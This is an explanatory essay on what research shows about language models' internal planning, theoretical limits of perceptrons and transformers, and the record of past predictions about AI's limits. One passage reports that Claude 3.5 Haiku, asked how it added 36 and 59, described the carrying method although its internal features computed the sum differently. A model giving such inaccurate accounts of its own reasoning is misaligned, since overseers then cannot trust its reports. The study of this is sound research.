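A language model produces one token at a time, so one might expect it to choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic started with this hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* that uses 30 million *features* to imitate the units. Many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features increased or reduced the activity of others. They tested the resulting hypothesis about the original model by strengthening or suppressing features in that model and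 recording how its output changed.

One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when the researchers did so at the line break.

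The features also affected the words leading up to the last one. Suppressing "rabbit" replaced the comparison before it with a phrase that led to "habit". The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the injected word. For example, a couplet about moonlight ended with a lone white rabbit.

This is a counterexample to the premise that a program working one token at a time can't take account of what comes later. The sentence was only a few words long, but its final word influenced the earlier ones.

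The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may have missed some of the features. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for publication. The method also took the attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless says without qualification that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

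### Do other models do the same?

Outsiders can't examine the inside of Claude, so later researchers turned to models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first set out what would count as planning. (Ameisen also worked on the 2025 study, so the two are not fully independent.) They require an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

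- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Being able to read a later word from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model is planning. A program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on isn't planning, even though an observer can predict its output far ahead. Even if the representation causes the later word, the model may not be planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already have a representation of Austin that later makes it produce the name. But "is" would come next whatever the capital, so the representation probably plays no part in producing "is".

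Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so to produce "an" reliably, a model has to take account of a word it hasn't reached. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common. The middle two did better as size increased, but only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

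The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made models that had succeeded do worse. In cases where a model had failed, it often got the article right when the researchers multiplied the features by five. Multiplying random features didn't help.

In rhyming couplets, by contrast, Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning, even in the larger models, although these models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme before they needed it. They did find some backward planning when they strengthened features for a chosen word while a model was writing prose, and the effect grew with model size.

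Two other papers also link planning to model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models tested, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. If a model has already selected a rhyme by the line break, a probe should find it there more easily than at the start of the next line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model in each showed this difference clearly. But as the example of the even numbers shows, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

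*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) challenges the 2025 result most directly. Jacopin repeated the experiment with four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, changing features at different token positions. In all seven combinations of model and feature set, the change affected the rhyme at only one position. In six of them, this was the last token before the rhyme. Changes at the line break had no effect.

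Jacopin also changed features at the line break and then let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme didn't change. In a further test, he copied the model's entire internal state at the line break, rather than changing features, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

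Jacopin says this limits the scope of the original finding but doesn't refute it. His models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he had to find features by a different method, which favours features that directly produce a word over features that represent a plan. The test with the whole internal state avoids that bias, so the rhyme probably isn't decided at the line break, at least in these small models.

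All the models in these experiments produce one token at a time, but only some show signs of planning a rhyme, so we can't tell from this feature of the design whether a model plans. The number of weights is also part of the design, and it seems to help predict which models plan, but the evidence is a pattern in a few model families. Nobody has derived from the architecture how large a model must be to choose "an" correctly, as one can derive how much oxygen a kilogram of kerosene needs to burn.

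### What the dispute is about

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Guest and colleagues apply it to people who know a network's structure, purpose and mathematics. Many of their opponents reserve it for people who also know the procedure the trained network carries out. Both sides accept that networks consist of matrices, that gradient descent sets the weights, and that the output is hard to predict. Understanding comes in degrees in both senses. A mechanic and a metallurgist can both understand a car engine while knowing different things about it.

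Other parts of the disagreement are about facts:

- **Do trained networks carry out general procedures?** Some do. The network that added by rotating angles is a clear case, because the researchers could describe its procedure and check it. How much of a large language model works in this way is unknown.
- **Can people find and describe these procedures?** The work on Claude succeeded for about a quarter of the prompts. Gyges suspects that some networks have no description shorter than the network itself, in which case full understanding would be impossible.
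- **Does the design fix what a network can do?** It rules out some tasks, such as reporting news that never reached the model. It didn't tell anyone in advance whether a language model would prepare its rhymes.

Databases are a less helpful comparison for neural networks than pendulums. People wrote the program that searches a database, so they know how it retrieves the contents even if the contents surprise them. In a neural network, training produces both the contents and the method. Describing a network as compressed data leaves open how it compresses them. A file of a million sums can be compressed by dropping some digits or by working out and storing the rules of arithmetic, but only the rules would give correct answers to sums outside the file.

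Guest and colleagues are right to object when companies use mystery as advertising, but the companies' motives don't affect whether researchers know how a model selects a rhyme. The knowledge that Guest and colleagues defend, of a network's structure and purpose, doesn't by itself rule out any particular task.

### Ignorance of the mechanism is not evidence of ability

The opposite mistake is to reason that nobody knows what happens inside a language model, so it can probably plan, reason or even have experiences. This mistake comes partly from the word "could", because "it could be planning" may mean only that we have not ruled planning out, but can be misread as a claim that the model is able to plan.

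Not knowing how a system works would be evidence that it has an ability only if we were more likely to be ignorant about systems with that ability than about systems without it. The smallest Qwen-3 model has 600 million weights, far too many for anyone to understand by reading them. It always chose "a" before "accountant", so it wasn't choosing the article to fit the next word. The 14-billion-weight model was also too large to understand by reading its weights, but it did plan in this simple sense. We were ignorant about how both models worked, so our ignorance wasn't evidence of planning.

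It is a similar mistake to infer a trained network's abilities from theory. Large enough networks can in principle carry out any algorithm, but that doesn't show that training has produced a particular algorithm in a particular network.

People can also mistake evidence of one ability for evidence of another. Preparing a rhyme a few words ahead meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. Running a project for six months involves keeping track of goals, noticing failures and changing course, and the couplet experiments tested none of these. Someone who cites the rabbit couplet to show that a model can run a project is using "plan" in two senses.

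We can't fill the gap by asking the model, either. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features computed that the sum was near 92, while another computed that it ended in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. This explanation didn't match what the researchers had found inside the model. Its training data contain many written explanations of addition, so it could learn to produce one without using the method described.

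## What do mathematical proofs about an AI architecture establish?

A mathematical proof can show that every network of a certain design fails at a task, including networks nobody has trained yet. A bound premise needs this kind of support. But a proof is about a formal model, which has its own definitions of a network, an input and a correct answer. Anyone who applies the proof to a real system has to show that the system fits those definitions and that the practical task is the one in the theorem.

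### What one unit cannot compute

In *Perceptrons* (1969), the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied simple networks built around a *linear threshold unit*. With two inputs, such a unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. It can't compute *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A unit that did so would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
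- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is also above zero. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, however long anyone trains the unit.

One added layer solves the problem. Units A and B both read the inputs, and a third unit reads A and B:

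| x₁ | x₂ | A: is x₁ + x₂ > 0.5? | B: is x₁ + x₂ > 1.5? | Output: is A − B > 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first layer of Minsky and Papert's *perceptrons* consisted of fixed detectors, each connected to only some of the inputs. A threshold unit then weighted and summed the detectors' outputs. One task Minsky and Papert considered was *parity*, deciding whether an odd number of inputs equal 1. With two inputs, this is exclusive-or.

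Suppose a perceptron computes the parity of n inputs, and each of its detectors depends on at most k of them. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change their parity, so the weighted sum averaged over all rearrangements still gives the right answers. This average depends only on m, the number of inputs equal to 1, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to be positive when m is odd and negative when m is even, so it changes sign n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n, which means at least one detector depends on every input.

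Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would take a network outside this class. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used gradient descent to train networks with an added layer, and these networks learned exclusive-or and parity. The 1969 theorems are still true, but they don't cover these networks. Anyone who cited them against neural networks in general wrongly assumed that all neural networks belong to the class the theorems cover.

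### Universal approximation

Around 1989, George Cybenko and other mathematicians proved that a network with one layer of units between its inputs and outputs can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like, provided that layer has enough units.

For a function of one input, a network can approximate the curve with bars, as in a bar chart. Two threshold units can mark an interval, like the units that detected temperatures between 18 °C and 24 °C, and a weight sets the height of the bar. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the curve's slope is never steeper than 1, fifty bars, each 0.02 wide, can keep the error within 0.01.

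The same method needs far more units when there are more inputs. With ten inputs and fifty intervals for each, there are 50¹⁰ blocks, or about 10¹⁷. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network exists, but that network may be larger than anyone can build. A smaller network is often enough, but we can't tell from the theorem when that is the case.

### One pass through a transformer

Universal approximation theorems allow the network to be as large as the function requires. Theorems about transformers usually keep the network fixed while the input gets longer, and they then establish limits on what the network can compute.

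These theorems compare transformers with *circuits*, which are layers of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

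Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰. The result applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It holds for all possible weights, so it also limits what training can achieve.

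One task this might rule out is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of n instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one at a time takes n rounds. It is faster to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions then takes ten rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more. A transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the list, so a long enough list takes more rounds than the layers can provide.

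Most complexity theorists think no method can track the cups in the same number of rounds for every list, but nobody has proved it. The argument that a one-pass transformer can't track the cups for lists of every length therefore has three premises of different strength. Engineers can check the first, that the model answers in one pass and has a fixed number of layers. The second, that one pass stays inside TC⁰, is a theorem. The third, that tracking the cups needs more than TC⁰, is a conjecture.

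Unconditional limits are hard to prove. For example, proving that encoders (transformers in which every position can use information from every other) can't do a task would also prove new limits on certain circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) say in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that this would be a technical breakthrough.

### What written steps add

A language model can write intermediate steps before it answers, called its *chain of thought*, and read them back as it goes. To track the cups, it can write down their order after each instruction. Each new step then depends only on the last written order and the next instruction, which one pass can easily handle.

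Merrill and Sabharwal proved that what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it may write:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most a little more. It still can't decide whether one place can be reached from another in every network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute in one reading, including the cups |
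| About n² | Also the problem of the one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n |

The limit for log n steps again depends on an unproved conjecture. The positive results also assume a slightly unusual transformer. For example, its attention gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the others, whereas commercial models give some weight to every position. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

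The number of steps can also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps is a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

### From the formal model to a real one

These theorems allow inputs of any length, but a real model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, has a fixed maximum. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Together, the theorem and the conjecture imply that every one-pass transformer fails to track the cups at some length, but they don't determine which length. A network with enough layers can combine 256,000 instructions by repeatedly pairing them in only 18 rounds, so the theorem alone can't show that a particular commercial model will fail on a list that fits in its window.

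A proof's conclusion can also depend on small differences in its definitions. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a one-pass transformer can't compute parity if each attention unit uses only the best-matching position. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that does compute parity, but it uses the kind of attention that real models have, so the two results don't contradict each other.

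Experiments can supply the lengths that the theorems leave out, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best average accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach on it. It then imagines that a model writes a chain of thought and someone replaces the chain with filler before the model answers. Whoever chooses the filler doesn't look at the chain, so the final answer comes from only a fixed number of passes. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

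One of their tasks is a version of the cups in which every instruction amounts to an even number of swaps. There are 60 possible final orders, and for long lists the ceiling on accuracy is 1/60, the same as guessing. (When majority gates are allowed, any proof of this ceiling has to assume the unproved conjecture, since a proof without it would settle the conjecture.) The researchers trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models trained to write down the current order as they went solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what the models had written. Models without a chain of written steps did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, though those with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

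The researchers also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights on competition mathematics. Erasing their chains of thought reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in a chain barely reduced accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the theorem doesn't explain the loss. The tested models relied on their chains, but a different transformer might solve many of the same problems in one pass.

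He and colleagues therefore establish a limit on what any transformer can compute, however it was trained. They also show that the cups task requires more than this limit allows, provided the conjecture is true. They don't show the same for competition mathematics.

### A transformer that can run any program

A system is *Turing complete* if it can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing complete. They showed that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any function a computer program can compute, if given the right prompt.

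In this construction, the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a symbol, jump to another instruction depending on whether the current symbol is 0 or 1, or stop. The transformer writes a record of each step it carries out. To find the symbol at a given place on a tape, it searches this record for the last time the program wrote there. The construction uses only 23 distinct tokens.

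Part of the transformer is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With u and v equal to 0 or 1, exclusive-or becomes

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u).

This is another added-layer solution to the problem that defeats a single threshold unit.

The theorem applies to a model whose weights Qiu and colleagues chose so that it would execute these programs. It doesn't show that every language model has a prompt for every task. A commercial model gets its weights from training instead. A model with random weights has the same type of architecture, but no prompt will get that model to do arithmetic reliably. Qiu and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic, attention that picks out only the best matches, and a chain of thought as long as the program requires. A real model's context window limits how much it can remember, just as a laptop's memory does.

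This result is consistent with the limit on one-pass transformers because it applies to a transformer that may write as many steps as it needs. It refutes the claim that no transformer can carry out a general algorithm.

### Why "can represent" does not mean "will learn"

A proof that a network can compute something usually shows that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them from a given set of examples. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper limits on what a transformer can compute also apply to what it learns, but their positive results don't imply that it will learn to use its intermediate steps well.

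A function that a network can represent can still be very hard for training to find. Suppose there are 50 binary inputs, and the right answer is the parity of a hidden subset of them, meaning whether the subset contains an odd or even number of 1s. A small network or a short program can represent this function. But there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵, and a nearly correct guess at the subset scores no better than a bad one, so training can't find it by gradually improving a guess.

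To see why, suppose the guess leaves out one input that belongs to the hidden subset. The guess is right when that input is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right half the time. Any other wrong subset is also right half the time. It fails whenever the inputs that are in only one of the two subsets contain an odd number of 1s, which is true of half of all possible combinations of inputs. Gradient descent therefore finds almost no small improvements to follow until the network has nearly the whole answer.

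The task is much easier to learn when the examples include the intermediate steps. If each example shows the running parity after each relevant input, the network only has to learn which input comes next and how to compute exclusive-or. The function is the same either way, so a theorem about what the network can represent does not show this difference in difficulty.

Other proofs concern what a model learns in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) presents a proof that transformers can learn to reason in steps and then handle problems longer than those in their training data. Such a proof needs assumptions about the training procedure and the data as well as the architecture, so it applies to fewer real systems than a limit that holds for all weights.

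### Do errors build up over a long answer?

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token in a 1,000-token answer independently has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

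The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model never recovers from an error. If the model later corrects 99% of its errors, only 1 token in 10,000 has an uncorrected error, and the probability that a 1,000-token answer has no uncorrected errors is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

Recovery also matters if we only care whether the model ends up in the right place. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, the probability p of being on track settles where the two flows balance:

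e × p = r × (1 − p), so p = r/(r + e).

If e is 0.01 and r is 0.1, p is about 0.91 and stays there however long the text gets. Most of these texts will still contain errors. LeCun's premise that every token must be right holds only for some tasks. Errors would be unacceptable in a legal contract, but they may not matter in rough working that leads to a correct final answer.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one place doesn't change the chance of a mistake elsewhere. Without this assumption, we can't work out the share of flawless answers from an average error rate of 0.01. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, a model could have that error rate because it gets every token wrong in 1% of its answers and makes no errors in the rest, so that 99% are flawless. It could also have that rate because it makes exactly ten errors in every answer, so that none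 are flawless.

The difficulty LeCun describes is still real. If uncorrected errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate, the chance of a flawless answer always shrinks as the answer gets longer. At a rate of 0.01 per token, it falls below one half after 69 tokens, and at 0.0001 after about 6,900. A model that corrects 99% of its errors can therefore write about a hundred times as much before it reaches the same risk, but an answer of 100,000 tokens would still have only about a 0.00005 chance of being flawless. Finding out whether a real model behaves this way requires measuring how often it makes errors, how they cluster and how many it corrects, because none of these follow from the fact that it writes one token at a time.

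### Is human-level AI mathematically impossible?

Some arguments aim to rule out far more than a single architecture. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, argue that mathematics makes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, impossible. Their argument is roughly this:

1. **Membership premise:** an AGI would be a machine that people engineer from a mathematical model.
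2. **Bound premise:** no mathematical model can adequately predict the behaviour of a complex system such as the brain.
3. **Requirement premise:** to engineer human-level intelligence, people would need such a model of the brain.

They use "complex system" to mean one whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, among other things, so past averages are a poor guide to its future. Turbulent water is a simple example.

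In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, rejects the requirement premise. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour (producing the same outputs by any method) from emulating it (following the same procedure in detail). Human abilities vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range. People get by with incomplete knowledge of the world. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need a proof of perfect safety to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

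Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect model. They say that nobody has even the beginnings of an adequate model of how a parrot deals with a new situation, let alone a person. But if an approximate model might be enough, they have to show that every approximate model falls short. They argue that an approximate model's errors would grow exponentially. That would prevent it from predicting what a particular brain will do, but an AGI doesn't need to predict any particular brain. A computer simulation of a double pendulum soon stops matching the real one, but it still moves the way a double pendulum does.

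People can also build things without an adequate model of how they work, such as wings tested in wind tunnels and the network that learned to add by rotating angles. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network can respond only within the scope of its training data, but the complexity of the brain is not evidence that networks have this limit.

Rapaport also questions the bound premise. He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that no known mathematics can model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no possible mathematics could. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Such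 a revolution may be very unlikely, but people have developed new mathematics before, as they did with calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the *halting problem*, the problem of writing a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to a proof that no such program exists. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. If we give D its own text, it stops if H predicts that it won't, and runs forever if H predicts that it will. H is therefore wrong about D. This reasoning applies to every candidate for H, including programs nobody has written yet.

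Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. He compares their argument to claiming that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. His criticism doesn't show that AGI is possible, and he wrote in 2023 that large language models only appeared to reason and plan.

American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) also reaches a mathematical-sounding conclusion without a theorem. It ranks machines by what they can learn, from simple automation up to machines that create, reason and understand. It reports that no working machines exist at the top two levels, and concludes from the ranking that human intelligence is not computable. But the ranking only records what people had built by 2019. Something is uncomputable if no possible program computes it, so showing that would take an argument that covers every program, as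 the halting proof does.

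## How have claims about what AI cannot do turned out?

Few claims about what AI can't do come with a proof. Most rest on the design and past performance of current systems, so people have to wait to find out whether the claims are true. Judging a claim fairly also requires checking its original wording, because people often make such claims stronger when they repeat them.

### Dreyfus on chess

Many people remember the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for saying that computers would never play good chess. He was responding to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared this forecast with the results up to then. A program that Simon had helped write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur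 chess."

That sentence describes the programs of 1965, and neither it nor his remark about the ten-year-old is a prediction. But Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that people turned the remark into a prediction as they repeated it. By 1997 journalists were reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. His contemporaries read him similarly. Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a part headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". In 1967 Dreyfus had lost to MacHack, an MIT program that was the first to play in human tournaments and receive a chess rating, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*.

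Dreyfus did make predictions elsewhere in the report. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas, and wrote that the one containing chess was "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers. He also thought that the boundary of what they could do was near. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he added that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. His argument was roughly this:

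1. **Membership premise:** a chess program is a digital computer program that follows explicit rules.
2. **Bound premise:** such a program can only "count out" possible moves and replies, perhaps with rules of thumb to shorten the search.
3. **Requirement premise:** strong chess takes more than counting out.

He supported the third premise by noting that good players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, because they notice a promising part of the board first and calculate afterwards. For a computer that can't do this, the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with each move it looks ahead. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means examining 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁵.

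But a chess program can skip most positions without missing anything, because once it has found one reply that makes a move bad, it doesn't need to examine the others. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, was already in use in the 1960s. At best it reduces the number of final positions to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million. IBM's Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). Growth is still exponential with pruning, so Dreyfus was right about the obstacle, but he overestimated how much insight a program needs to play well despite it.

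Martin and Williams find another gap in the requirement premise. Dreyfus considered three ways to play chess by computer: following every line of play to the end, searching with rules of thumb, or using a mathematical shortcut like the one for nim. In nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. The shortcut is to write the number of matches in each row in binary and apply exclusive-or to each column of digits. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101, so the result is 010. Taking two matches from the first row changes it to 000. A player who always leaves 000 wins without looking ahead.

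Besides its search, Deep Blue used a fourth method, which drew on 700,000 stored grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, it gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen and won with. In some positions it simply played the proven move. The program could therefore use the players' judgement without anyone having to state it as rules, which Dreyfus had thought impossible.

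Dreyfus later insisted he had always accepted that computers could in principle play championship chess. Martin and Williams find support for this in his 1965 report, which says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules. (The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* says that his 1992 book dismissed championship chess computers as permanent science fiction, which is hard to reconcile with the 1965 passage.) His mistake was therefore about what computers could do in practice.

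### Dreyfus on language

Dreyfus made a stronger claim about another of his four areas, calling it "totally intractable" for digital computers. This area included solving riddles, translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns. He argued that people rely on context and tolerate ambiguity in these activities, whereas a digital computer needs discrete, unambiguous information. He thought serious progress would require a completely different kind of machine.

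Language models now translate and hold conversations, and they run on digital computers, so the limit Dreyfus claimed for such machines is false. The computer follows exact rules when it multiplies weights by inputs, but those rules aren't about riddles or grammar. Dreyfus took a limit on programs with hand-written rules of language and applied it to everything a digital computer can run. Yet he wrote in his own 1972 book that a digital machine can simulate an analogue one if a precise mathematical function relates the analogue machine's inputs to its outputs. The same is true of a neural network.

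Dreyfus was more successful as a critic of forecasts. Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus also quoted a researcher who wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. He described a pattern in which early success on easy tasks led to bold promises and then disappointment, and joked that the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *AI prediction case study 2* judges that Dreyfus was often right in 1965, and for the right reasons, but was overconfident about AI's limits because he didn't foresee that researchers would develop new methods.

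### LeCun on the object and the table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought a model couldn't learn from text. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would therefore never learn it from text.

LeCun's argument has the same form as the sound argument that a model can't report a football match played after its training text ended. The dates guarantee that the match result is missing from the text, but nobody can check that a physical fact is missing from everything people have written. A model may also work out the fact from many sentences about passengers on trains and glasses on trays. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were answering LeCun's question correctly, so the prediction was wrong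 as originally worded. Transcripts of the interview might have supplied the answer, but the chatbots could also answer similar questions about other objects.

LeCun has also made a broader argument, based on quantities of data, that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that a large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte per second. The child has therefore received 16,000 × 3,600 × 10⁶, or about 6 × 10¹³, bytes of visual data, which he rounds to 10¹⁴.

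But the two totals are about the same, so the calculation doesn't show that the model has too little data. The conclusion also depends on the premise that human-level intelligence requires something that vision provides and text doesn't. People blind from birth are evidence against the claim that vision is necessary, though they still learn from touch, sound and movement. Whether text alone is enough remains open, and this is becoming harder to test because many leading models are also trained on images.

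### Chollet on new puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test called ARC to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, summarises Chollet's view at the time. He thought language models only appeared to reason, because they had seen so many problems that they could match new ones against old ones. He also thought they would not be able to solve novel problems or do the work of AI researchers, however large they became.

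At the time, the evidence seemed to support him. GPT-4o, one of the best models available, scored about 5% on ARC. Models also did badly at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and their scores dropped almost to zero when researchers disguised the problems by changing the words. But the post points out that the disguised problems used odd phrases, such as one object "feasting" another, which made them unnecessarily hard for a system that had learned English. A commenter found faults in another planning test, which asked for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik. These add up to 16 days, so the trip is possible only if each day of travel between cities counts twice.

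The post gave a 10% chance that language models alone would reach 85% on ARC before a hybrid system did. A later edit says that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on the blocks problems, even when they were disguised. In December 2024 its successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

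Whether o3 refutes Chollet's earlier claim depends on whether it counts as a language model. Chollet had long favoured combining neural networks with a search through possible programs, and he guessed that o3 was searching through chains of thought in a similar way. His claim could still be true if "language model" means only a model that answers at once, but it is false if the term includes every system built by training such a model further.

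### How quickly two hard tests moved

Chollet and colleagues then made the puzzles harder. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) they reported a best score of 3.0%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 92.5%.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, rose just as fast. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the higher score, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

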